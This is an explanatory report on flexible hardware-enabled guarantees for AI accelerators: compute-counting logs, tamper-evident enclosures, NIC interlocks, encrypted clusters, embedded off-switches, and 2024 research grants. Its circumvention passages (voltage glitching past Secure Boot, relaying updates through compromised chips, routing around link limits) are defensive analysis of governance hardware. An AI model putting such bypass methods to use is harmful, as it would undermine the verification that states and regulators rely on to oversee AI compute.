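# Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees for AI chips: prototypes and engineering roadmaps since 2024

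## What a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is and what has to be built

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed addition to the chips that train and run AI models. It has two main components. The guarantee processor is a small, auditable processor that monitors how the AI chip is used and checks whether that use follows agreed rules. The secure enclosure is a physical barrier around both chips that reveals tampering or responds to it. The design is called flexible because the parties to an agreement could change the rules later by issuing new software, without replacing any hardware.

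The proposal builds on two think-tank reports from January 2024: a RAND working paper on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms and *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, developed the original flexHEG concept. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), presented it in August 2024. An interim report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), assessed its feasibility. ARIA then commissioned a three-part series, dated April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025)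 covers the engineering, and the third part covers international agreements.

### Why the chip

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as an Nvidia GPU, built for the calculations used to train and run AI models, which are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. One accelerator is far too slow to train a leading model. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Petrie and Aarne note that the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and that confirmed hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions.

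Engineers connect accelerators at two levels. In Nvidia's NVL72, a system that fills one or two racks, 72 accelerators exchange data over very fast links called NVLink. Network interface controllers (NICs) then connect each system to the rest of the data center. During training, each accelerator does part of the work and repeatedly exchanges intermediate results with others. A rule about a training run therefore applies to thousands of devices at once, and any one of them may appear, on its own, to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

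Computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need power-hungry facilities that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of training, can be counted. The EU AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But developers report the figures themselves, and Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of checking them.

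Within one country, a cloud provider could do some of that checking. Rival states may have no inspector that both would allow into their AI programs, and flexHEG is meant to fill that role. The supply chain for advanced accelerators is also very concentrated, so adding a mechanism to a few product lines could cover most of the relevant chips.

### One training run, followed through

Suppose a developer has promised to keep a training run below 10^26 FLOP and wants to prove to a foreign government that it did so, without disclosing the model's design, its training data or the exact amount of computation. Petrie and Aarne sketch how this could work with a guarantee processor that acts as an interlock, meaning that all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through it.

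The operator first switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, so that no earlier results survive. On restart, each guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets a counter to zero. It then counts the accelerator's operations using the chip's performance counters, the code sent to the chip or an approximation from its power draw. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log, which lists every accelerator that could have influenced the data, with an operation count for each. The receiving accelerator's guarantee processor adds any new sources to its own log. For a source already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

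Let L_i(s) be the count that guarantee processor i holds for source s. When processor i receives a log from processor j, it sets L_i(s) to max(L_i(s), L_j(s)) for every s. The total count for an output is the sum of L_i(s) over all sources.

Keeping a separate entry for each source prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and passes its result to B, which performs 1,000 more and returns the result. If each kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. With separate entries, A adds 2,000 and 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

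A developer could still try to hide earlier computation by presenting its results as training data. The guarantee processor would therefore record a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change) of all incoming data. An auditor could later confirm having inspected data with that hash. Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose hash someone had registered months before. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a three-month delay, a developer limited to 10^26 FLOP per run would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

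When training ends, the guarantee processors condense their logs. The 2025 overview by Petrie and colleagues describes the log entries as receipts. If devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a model, its training took X+Y+Z FLOP in total. From that total, the devices can derive the weaker claim that training took less than some limit. Only this weaker claim and a hash identifying the model have to leave the data center. A guarantee processor signs them as a certificate, using a private key held inside the enclosure. The foreign government uses the matching public key to confirm that a genuine device issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it since.

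The sketch makes the large assumption that each guarantee processor can correctly count its own accelerator's operations. The certificate also covers only one model, so it cannot rule out a second, larger run on other machines. To show that no such run took place, the developer would have to produce receipts that cover everything its chips did, including idle time, and add up to the chips' total capacity. The other side would then need an independent way to know how many chips the developer owns, which no flexHEG device can provide.

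If the parties later agree on a lower limit, they write new software for the guarantee processor, which accepts it only with valid signatures from at least k of n named parties. The device computes the hash of the update, checks each signature against a stored public key, skips duplicates and unknown signers, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. With five parties and a threshold of three, no two parties could change the rules on their own. An update may also change who has to approve the next one.

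Getting the update onto the machines is a separate problem. If the developer only wants to prove what it has done, installation can be voluntary, because each certificate identifies the rules behind it. But a developer that wanted to escape the lower limit would keep running the old software. The proposed remedy is an operating licence that expires, perhaps every three months, and specifies the oldest software version allowed. Without a valid licence, the guarantee processor stops the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues point out that the licence needs to expire because the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block any "stop" signal.

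### Past use, future use and who might cheat

The certificate is a claim about past use, while the licence enforces a rule about future use. They place quite different demands on the enclosure because different people might attack it in each case.

CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. It uses "adversary" for anyone trying to circumvent the mechanism, including an otherwise friendly company evading a regulation. In a minimally adversarial setting, the adversary has little reason to cheat and will not put serious money or skill into it, so the security features already on commercial chips may be enough.

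A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection. Petrie and Aarne count companies subject to domestic regulation as covert adversaries. A company has to worry about whistleblowers, so it can involve few people and can tamper only with devices it could plausibly report as lost. They cite the precedent of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests. A state secretly breaching a treaty is also a covert adversary, but it might assign hundreds of specialists to the task and might have helped design the hardware.

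An overt adversary breaks the rules openly. It could assign thousands of experts to find a weakness and then exploit it on all its accelerators.

Tamper evidence, a trace that an inspector can find afterwards, works against the covert adversary. If a developer opens an enclosure to copy the signing key or reset a counter, an inspector later finds the damage and the other side stops believing the certificates. Because the deterrent is the prospect of discovery, inspections have to take place, and any misuse before then must be tolerable. Tamper evidence does not restrain a government that has decided to leave the agreement and does not care if the tampering is discovered.

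Future rules need tamper response, meaning that the enclosure must detect an intrusion and permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker reaches the logic that enforces the rule. Erasing the keys is enough to stop forged certificates, but it may leave a working chip with someone who no longer wants certificates. A binding limit therefore requires disabling the chip itself.

How much of this is achievable remains disputed. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* required that no technically viable bypass exist, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering, and aimed to avoid the need for chip registries or human inspections. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues thought the strongest form of the concept was probably infeasible for early versions. They expected occasional inspections to be necessary in practice, along with a registry of owners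 and locations. They therefore widened the definition of flexHEG to include devices that verify but do not enforce.

Petrie and Aarne judge that nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That cost matters more than whether an attack is possible, because stealing a model might take one compromised device, while escaping a licensing scheme could take thousands or millions. Ansari concludes that the right standard is tamper-evident assurance, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. This seems right for verification, but evidence of tampering does not stop an adversary who tampers openly, so enforcing future limits still requires an enclosure that is harder to defeat.

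### The parts that must exist

Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for a full system. For judging progress they reduce to six pieces of work:

- The secure enclosure, which could surround a single chip, a server tray or a whole rack. It has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip and let data connections through. It also has to cope with hardware that fails often, since every repair is an opportunity to tamper.
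- The guarantee processor. States that distrust each other must be able to inspect its design and satisfy themselves that it contains no back door. It needs protected storage for keys, a reliable clock and enough computing power to run the checks.
- Access to workload data. An interlock at the NIC is attractive because a third party might be able to supply the NIC, but traffic between accelerators inside an NVL72 travels over NVLink and does not pass through it. The guarantee processor would have to read the accelerator's memory directly or observe that traffic in some other way.
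- Automated checks, the programs that turn raw observations into a yes or no. Many would work from a compute graph, a record of the operations in a workload and the data flowing between them. Counting operations is among the easier checks. Deciding whether a model underwent reinforcement learning is harder, and the purpose for which somebody will use the result is not visible on the chip.
- The update process, including the signatures, the licences and an agreement about who holds the signing keys.
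- Integration, meaning that all of this runs together on current accelerators without slowing them noticeably or raising frequent false alarms, and in time for the large data-center build-outs (the two authors aimed at 2027).

The pieces depend on one another. Even a perfect check on a properly working guarantee processor proves nothing if the data is falsified or someone has extracted the processor's key. The roadmap in Petrie and Aarne has separate projects for the first four pieces, followed by integration. The update process has no project of its own, presumably because manufacturers of consumer devices already sign their firmware in a similar way.

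### Four grades of readiness

Claims that a flexHEG component "exists" can mean very different things, so the evidence needs sorting.

| Grade | Evidence that earns it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Paper design | A published account specific enough for other engineers to criticize | Whether it works at all |
| Bench demonstration | One component works in a laboratory, with observable results | Whether it works with the other parts and at data-center speeds |
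| Integrated prototype | Components work together on a real accelerator | Scale, maintenance and long-term reliability |
| Deployed | Operators use it in normal service | Whether it withstands adversaries stronger than those it has met |

The counting scheme described above is a paper design, though some of its components rank much higher for other purposes. H100 chips already ship with counters that track operations, but Ansari notes that these are accessible through firmware interfaces and were designed for debugging, not to resist an owner who wants to falsify them. A component in commercial use for one job rates no higher than a bench demonstration for another until somebody has shown it doing the second job. Security is a separate question at every grade, because a device can work flawlessly for cooperative users and fail within a day against a skilled attacker.

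Ansari uses a different four-point scale: "speculative", "requires R&D", "near-term" and "currently deployable". It is adapted from the technology readiness levels (TRLs) that engineers use, which run from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a proven system, and its ratings are partly forecasts of the effort still needed. Ansari rates on-chip metering of computation, including flexHEG designs, as "requires R&D" (TRL 2 to 3), partly because functional prototypes are lacking. The rating comes from a literature review that took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues had already mentioned an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements, so even a working unit would do little to solve the enclosure problem.

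## Design reports: what has been worked out on paper

Between January 2024 and September 2025, the published designs moved from describing particular restrictions that a chip could enforce to trying to specify a processor that could check rules that have not been written yet. Such a processor would be more useful for a treaty but is much harder to engineer. All of these are paper designs on the scale above.

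### From single restrictions to a programmable checker

In a RAND working paper on US export controls, Kulp and colleagues looked for technical features that could exempt an AI chip from two export classifications. One of their ideas, the "fixed set", recurs in later designs. The manufacturer would assemble accelerators into pods. Chips within a pod would exchange data at full speed, but their connection to anything outside it would be slow, so a buyer with many pods could not efficiently combine them into one training machine.

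CNAS made a broader case in the same month, arguing that export controls work on their own only if they reach very far, and that such controls hurt US chip firms and risk pushing American companies out of the supply chain. Its alternative, "on-chip governance", would enforce some of the controls through security features on the chip, including licences that a regulator renews periodically. *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) quotes CNAS author Tim Fist on a more ambitious possibility, in which a developer could deploy a model only after it scored above a threshold on a safety evaluation. This would require much more of the hardware than a connection limit does, because the chip would have to verify which evaluation had been run and on which model.

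*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), also by James Petrie, describes a minimal form of licensing that a firmware update could add to existing chips, provided the chips have certain common security features.

In the interim report of August 2024, Petrie and colleagues turned these ideas into a complete design with six components: a tamper-responsive enclosure, a mechanism to disable the accelerator, a "secure processor" (the guarantee processor of the later reports), an interlock, an update process and encrypted links between devices. They wanted the processor on its own chip, partly because outsiders could audit a small separate chip more easily than a block inside a closed-source accelerator. With separate chips, however, somebody could intercept accelerators before assembly and use them without restrictions, unless each accelerator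 was designed not to work without its paired processor.

Petrie and colleagues then assessed their design against 18 objectives. Many of the entries amount to "likely possible", and some simply defer the question. The false-alarm rate, for example, "will depend on how the tamper sensors are calibrated". One of the few physical calculations concerns cooling. Suppose the enclosure wall sits between the chip and its cooler and consists of copper 2 cm thick. For a chip that gives off 700 watts over 820 square millimetres, the temperature difference across the wall is

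ΔT = (power × thickness) / (area × conductivity) = (700 × 0.02) / (0.00082 × 401) ≈ 42°C.

With the outside at 20°C, the chip would run at about 62°C, which is normal for a GPU, so heat alone does not rule out such an enclosure. But a solid copper plate contains no tamper sensors, and newer chips give off up to 1,200 watts.

The interim report focused on an enclosure that destroys the chip when somebody breaks in, but by April 2025 Petrie and Aarne recommended starting with a tamper-evident enclosure and putting the guarantee processor in the network interface card (NIC). They also concluded that nation-states can probably defeat the best enclosures, which was described as unclear in the interim report. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last report in the ARIA series, covers the uses such devices could have between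 states.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) brought in academic specialists in hardware security for *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The paper discusses four mechanisms (verifying workloads, verifying how a cluster is connected, checking location, and licensing) and lists attacks and open questions for each. Its designs are less detailed than those of Petrie and Aarne, but it examines more thoroughly how a limit on cluster size could fail.

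### The 25 requirements

Petrie and Aarne derive their 25 requirements from six goals.

| Goal | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Guarantees about past and future workloads | General-purpose logic; access to workload data; accurate timekeeping; control over the accelerator; automated checks |
| Security against circumvention and data theft | Protection against attacks that leave the device closed; resistance to attacks that open it; confidential and authenticated communication; confidential storage |
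| Updatable rules | A secure update process |
| No back doors | No hidden surveillance or control; no deliberate security flaws; outsiders can verify the system |
| Little burden on developers | Low added cost; low added power; compatible cooling; standard racks and connections; little effect on network speed; few false alarms; little effect on reliability; simple proof of compliance; little effect on daily work |
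| Deployment in time | Ready for large-scale use by 2027; works with different accelerators; can be added at short notice |

Nine of the 25 concern the burden on developers. A footnote suggests that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical circumstances, 5 percent if regulation requires it and 20 percent with high-level political backing. These figures are guesses, but the overheads discussed below can be compared against them.

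The list adds several considerations to those in the interim report: the effect on developers' daily work, compatibility with different accelerators, and integration at short notice for countries that sign a treaty without years of preparation. It no longer has a separate entry for protection against attackers who trigger the tamper response on many accelerators at once or delete the keys that authorize updates, which was an objective in the interim report. Petrie and Aarne discuss sabotage in an appendix, but a self-destruct mechanism in every leading data center seems dangerous enough to justify a requirement.

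Several requirements are also hard to satisfy together. Besides the conflict between sealing and repairs, a chip-level design gives the best access to data but cannot be added to existing accelerators. Apart from the 2027 deadline, no requirement includes a number, so a laboratory could not use the list as it stands to accept or reject a device. For example, the list calls for "infrequent false positives" but does not specify whether one alarm per thousand chips per year would be acceptable.

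### Four routes onto an accelerator

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions: building them into new accelerators, retrofitting existing accelerators with hardware, changing firmware, and running software on the host computer.

| Route | Security | Access to workload data | Dependence on the chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | Potentially the best; signals inside a chip are hard to alter | Potentially complete | Very high; the chipmaker has to change its design |
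| Retrofit | Easier to separate from the accelerator, so it relies on the enclosure | Through power readings, a spare slot or a replaced component | Lower, though fuller data access may need its help |
| Firmware | Limited by the protections already on the chip | Potentially deep, because processors on the chip can see its state | High; the device accepts only signed firmware |
| Software | Weakest against someone with physical access | Code and data that pass through the protected environment | Lowest, though it relies on the chipmaker's security features |

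If the guarantee processor is built into the accelerator chip, nobody can divert accelerators before the processor is added. Spreading it throughout the chip would make it harder to disable, but also harder for outsiders to audit and for engineers to adapt to another accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it a separate block within the chip, with a design that the chipmaker could publish.

A retrofitted processor might use a spare PCIe slot, the standard connection for add-in components. It could then use direct memory access (DMA) to read the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the model and intermediate results. Nvidia supports such reads by outside devices, but its confidential-computing mode blocked them as of April 2025. A retrofit that needed both the reads and that mode would therefore still depend on Nvidia.

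Firmware is attractive because the chips already have suitable processors. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU, and some of them can access everything on the chip, including its memory controllers. A security feature called Secure Boot runs firmware only if it carries the manufacturer's signature. An attacker with physical access to the chip may get around this by installing altered firmware and disturbing the supply voltage during the signature check, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Defences include repeating the check. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm what firmware does on a proprietary chip.

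Software on the host computer can run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and produce signed records of the code and data that a developer loaded. These records could help support claims about past use, but the software cannot enforce a limit because the developer can run different software without the checks.

Petrie and Aarne rank integrated hardware as the most secure option, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that security problems are especially severe when the same chips run the workload and verify it. Improving security then means delaying the whole AI chip, replacing it or changing its supply chain, which conflicts with the chipmaker's commercial interests. The alternative is to use separate verification hardware, so that each kind of hardware can specialize. The two positions are compatible, because a block inside the chip may be the hardest to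 remove, while a separate device is easier to improve without waiting for Nvidia. That ease of improvement favours retrofits for any early version.

### Why the data path, and why the NIC

A guarantee processor could monitor an accelerator by measuring its power draw or reading its performance counters, but an attacker may be able to falsify those readings. An interlock is harder to bypass because the accelerator cannot work with other devices without it. The interlock can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so the chipmaker has to disclose less.

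The interlock's position determines how fast it must be. An H100 transfers about 3,000 gigabytes per second to and from its memory, 900 over NVLink, and 128 over the PCIe connection that leads to the wider network. An interlock at the memory would have to handle more than 20 times as much data as one at the PCIe connection. To reduce the load, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor read from a buffer on the path and control the encryption hardware, leaving the rest of the data handling to other circuits.

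They prefer the NIC because it already carries traffic between servers, has programmable processors and encryption circuits, and can read accelerator memory through DMA. Modern NICs handle up to 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second. It is also already practical to replace the NIC with one from another supplier, as Amazon does by fitting its own in its NVL72 systems. Amazon's Nitro system already uses the NIC as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines.

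One alternative is to use the memory chips, which would give direct access to the workload, but current HBM has little or no programmable computing ability. Another is to use the plug-in module that manages a server. It is easy to replace and has little effect on performance, but it sits off the main data path, so it is easier to feed it false readings.

Besides the NVLink traffic that bypasses it, the NIC has a gap in its DMA reads, which pass through components that a sophisticated attacker might alter. In the rack layout that Petrie and Aarne describe, these NICs serve the back-end network, which links racks to each other. A separate front-end network carries traffic to the internet and to stored data such as saved copies of a model, so an interlock on the back-end NICs alone would miss anything that enters through the front end. To be the only way in, the interlock would have to cover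 both networks, and the enclosure would probably have to surround the entire rack to keep NVLink traffic inside. Large cloud companies would also have to give up some of their own network hardware and protocols, which Petrie and Aarne consider possible but costly.

The guarantee processor needs to be fairly powerful. One Nvidia Blackwell chip contains 192 main computing units, and Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to recompute the work of one of them, about 0.5 percent of the chip's output. It could then spot-check whether the accelerator ran the computation that the developer declared in a compute graph. To reduce the risk of a back door, they suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority answer, although each added supplier is another party that could sabotage the accelerator.

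### Forming an encrypted cluster

A guarantee processor that can monitor only its own accelerator needs reliable information from the others. Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol that sets up encrypted connections before a workload starts. It distributes keys with slow public-key encryption and encrypts the data with fast symmetric encryption, in which sender and receiver share one key.

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, with a unique ID for each device.
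2. Each guarantee processor reads this map and lists the devices to which it will send data.
3. It obtains their public keys. In one version it asks an outside governance system, which returns the keys with an approval certificate and may set limits on bandwidth or time. In a decentralized version it looks the keys up in a local table.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption hardware on its output path.
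5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends out the results.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys of its sources and can check that it has approval to communicate with them.
7. It loads the approved keys into the hardware on its input path, which can now decrypt the incoming data.

The choice in step 3 matters politically because an outside governance system requires every cluster to report its configuration before it starts work. This gives the parties to an agreement a useful view of who is assembling large clusters, and the governance system a veto. The decentralized version avoids both the reporting and the veto, but someone has to maintain the table of genuine devices. At present the manufacturer would normally do this. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table, so that anyone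 can compare them.

Each source uses one session key for all its recipients, because accelerators often send the same data to many others. An attacker who breaks into one device can use the keys stored there to read everything its sources send and to forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne would limit the forgery by having each device occasionally sign a summary of its past transmissions with its private key, which it never shares. They offer no similar remedy for the loss of confidentiality.

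If each of 1,000 devices communicates directly with all the others, step 5 requires 999,000 separate public-key encryptions, though a central service could reduce that number. Some network switches perform calculations on the data passing through them, such as adding up results from many accelerators. They could not do this with encrypted data, so they would need guarantee processors too.

### Limiting which chips may communicate

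The same protocol can restrict the size of a cluster, since a device without the key cannot read the data. O'Gara and colleagues compare two versions. In a fixed set, the members of a pod accept only each other. Under an adjustable cap, each chip checks the identity of its partners and communicates with no more than an authorized number of them, which a regulator can raise or lower. The fixed set is simpler, but chips in large clusters fail regularly, so operators need a secure way to admit replacements. The adjustable cap accommodates changes better, but it gives attackers another target, the mechanism that sets the number.

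Both versions share a weakness that O'Gara and colleagues describe. Developers often train by data parallelism, in which groups of accelerators hold copies of the same model, process different data, and then average the resulting updates. An attacker who compromised only a few devices could use them to carry the averaged updates between supposedly separate clusters, while most devices remained untouched and reported accurately. A licence on every chip avoids this weakness because an attacker would have to defeat it on each one.

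A subtler workaround would be to send data through the host computer's processor, which would be somewhat slower but would avoid the chip-to-chip links. Methods for training across distant sites also need less bandwidth as they improve, so a limit on outside connections could become less effective even without tampering.

It is also unclear which component should count the chips. Cluster-management software has information about the whole layout, but the operator runs that software and could change it. NICs and switches are harder to manipulate but have information only about the devices directly connected to them. Encrypting everything that leaves an accelerator avoids this problem, because the distribution of keys then determines the layout, but accelerators may not be able to handle the encryption overhead.

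### The encryption estimate for an H100

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting a connection takes up B × c / R of an accelerator's computing capacity, where B is the number of bytes per second on the connection, c is the number of operations needed to encrypt one byte, and R is the number of operations the accelerator can perform per second.

The estimate of c starts from AES-256, a standard encryption method that applies 14 rounds of about four operations to the data, or roughly 50 operations per byte. Authentication, which lets the receiver detect changes, adds about 25 more, for a total of 75. The value used for R is the H100's rate of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers.

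| Traffic to encrypt | Bandwidth | Operations needed per second | Share of H100 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NVLink traffic | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10^13 | About 3% |
| All memory traffic | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10^14 | About 11% |
| All PCIe traffic | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10^12 | About 0.5% |

The PCIe line in the published report mistakenly lists 3,000 gigabytes per second, which would give 11 percent again. The stated result of 0.5 percent fits the 128 gigabytes per second given earlier in the report.

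These figures are good only to an order of magnitude. The operation count is rough. The interim report used 60 operations per byte for encryption without authentication and credited the number to "Claude and wikipedia". More importantly, the H100 reaches its headline rate on matrix arithmetic, using circuits built for multiplying and adding. AES consists largely of byte substitutions and bit operations, which those circuits do not perform. The overhead could be much more than 3 percent if AES ran on the accelerator's general-purpose units, while dedicated encryption circuits could do the job with far less power. Petrie and Aarne also treat 3 percent of the operations as roughly 3 percent of the energy and board space, which the calculation does not support.

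The estimate suggests that encrypting the PCIe connection would add little overhead, which fits with the H100 already having hardware for it. Encrypting NVLink would exceed the 1 to 2 percent overhead that Petrie and Aarne think developers would normally accept, and encrypting memory would be tolerable only with strong political backing. A NIC that encrypts 100 gigabytes per second would need to be nine times as fast to keep up with the NVLink traffic of a single H100.

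The proposed encryption method, AES-GCM, can limit delay because the hardware can prepare the encrypting sequence before the data arrive, then combine the two almost instantly. However, the H100's existing PCIe encryption does add delay. AES-GCM also requires a new number, called a nonce, for every message encrypted under the same key. Reusing a nonce can reveal enough for an attacker to forge messages, so a small programming mistake could undo the protection.

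If full encryption requires too many resources, Petrie and Aarne propose a less demanding fallback. Two devices share a secret random schedule. Every block of data appears to carry a signature, but only the blocks on the schedule carry a real one, and the receiver checks some of those. If the receiver checks a fraction p of all blocks and an attacker alters m blocks without knowing which will be checked, the attacker escapes detection with a probability of about (1 − p)^m. With one block in a hundred checked, a single alteration goes undetected 99 percent of the time, but 500 alterations have less than a 1 percent chance of all going undetected. This may be enough to catch the smuggling of large amounts of data. It would not protect a short message that changes an operation count, so such messages would always need real signatures. The scheme also leaves the data unencrypted.

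### An off-switch spread through the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each new chip, which could disable the chip without relying on its enclosure. Each block controls an essential function, such as addition or data routing. The block starts with a usage allowance of zero, adds to it when it receives a valid licence, subtracts one for each operation and stops its function when the allowance runs out.

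To obtain a licence, the block generates a random number, called a nonce, which the owner sends to the authorizing body. That body signs a licence valid only for that nonce, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. A licence cannot be reused, and the chip contains no secret for an attacker to extract.

The aim is to reverse the attacker's usual advantage of needing to find only one weak point. The attacker would instead have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. A laboratory can edit circuits with a focused ion beam, but most such tools are too coarse for the smallest features on an advanced chip, and each chip would need thousands of precise edits.

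Petrie estimates that the signature circuit takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, this is 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks would therefore take up little space, but the difficulty of fitting them into the layout without slowing the chip is harder to estimate. Faulty blocks could also stop legitimate work.

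Some of the other numbers are less reliable. Petrie estimates that a chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, a possible concern for data centers that keep their machines off the internet, but ten thousand blocks with 16-byte nonces would send 160 kilobytes. He also describes a variant without cryptography, in which each licence reveals 50 of 10,000 secret bits. After five years, an attacker might know half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 per licence, or 2^25 possibilities, which would take about a year at one guess per second. But if a block issued a new nonce after each failed attempt, some nonces would happen to select mostly known bits. The chance of success per attempt would then average 0.75^50, or about one in 1.8 million, and the protection would last weeks.

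Having many blocks also does not protect against a weakness they all share. For example, someone who stole the authorizing key could issue valid licences for every block. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to authorize a licence and mixing block designs that rely on different kinds of cryptography.

This device is narrower than a flexHEG. It controls whether a chip runs and does not examine the workload, although Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or record computations. It would provide the means of enforcement that a retrofitted NIC lacks, but it depends completely on the companies that design the accelerators and cannot control chips they have already sold.

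### What a paper design can settle

By checking the published reports for consistency, anyone can find the misprinted PCIe bandwidth or the optimistic guessing estimate, and see that separate counts for each accelerator solve the double-counting problem. Rough calculations can also rule out unworkable ideas. If the estimates had been 300 percent of an H100's capacity for encrypting NVLink, or half of its area for 10,000 security blocks, there would be little reason to continue.

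A device's security depends on how it is built as well as how it is designed. A signature check can be correct on paper and still fail when the voltage drops. One hardware-security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a tamper-protected device for storing keys) they had been able to obtain. Petrie and Aarne note that nobody has publicly broken the four devices that currently hold the highest US certification for physical protection, though researchers did break an older IBM model. The lack of a public break is weak evidence of security, because hardware companies rarely invite leading laboratories to attack their products and a government that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet.

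Petrie and Aarne say they are most uncertain about integration at short notice. They do not know how far operators could reduce maintenance on AI accelerators, which determines whether a sealed enclosure is practical. They also do not know exactly when accelerators execute instructions and change their memory. If the guarantee processor reads the memory a moment too late, the data it was meant to check may already be gone.

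## Grants, calls for proposals and workshops

Some open questions about flexHEG, such as how often a sealed server needs repairs, can only be answered by building hardware. Almost all the publicly recorded money for flexHEG prototypes has come from a few private donors. Governments have paid for related security hardware, but for other purposes.

### The 2024 flexHEG round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants for a small group of philanthropists. In autumn 2024 it invited applications for flexHEG research in *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). It wanted to raise components from a technology readiness level (TRL) of 2 to 4 to a level of 6 or 7 and have "compelling prototypes" within 12 months. TRL 6 roughly means that a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. In terms of the four grades above, the goal was to move from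 paper designs and bench demonstrations to integrated prototypes. The timeline matched the August 2024 memo, which aimed for prototypes by the end of 2025.

Applicants could propose a single component, a complete system, a paper design or a critique of the assumptions behind flexHEG. The fund's security standard was more modest than the memo's, which required that no viable bypass exist. The fund accepted that a state might succeed in attacking a device, as long as attacking tens of thousands of chips would be too expensive to be attractive.

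The fund asked applicants to specify delivery dates and conditions for success. One of its examples was a prototype with a video demonstration, build notes, software and schematics. A video can show that a device works, but it is little evidence of whether the device would withstand a skilled attacker. Grantees had to release their work as open source by default, except for parts that publication might make less secure, such as tamper-evident components. This exception is reasonable, but it could leave outsiders with the least information about the enclosure, which is the part with the most doubtful security.

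Applications closed on 6 October 2024. Four recommenders estimated how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant. Two of them, Matthew "Vaniver" Gray and Richard Mallah, agreed to be named. The funders decided how far to defer to each recommender and could then adjust the final amounts. This method favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them find acceptable.

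The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended nine grants. The money came from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI and other technologies.

| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | – | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $682,000 | – | $96,000 | $778,000 |
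| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $547,000 | – | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | – | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | – | $85,000 | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | – | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute (two-thirds) and University of Massachusetts Amherst (one-third) | – | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
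| Mila | – | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | – | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,699,000** | **$1,000,000** | **$400,000** | **$4,099,000** |

These are recommended amounts. The fund said that some grants might not happen and that it might add others later. The listed grants account for almost all of the announced $4.1 million, so any addition would probably have to be small, replace another grant or raise the total.

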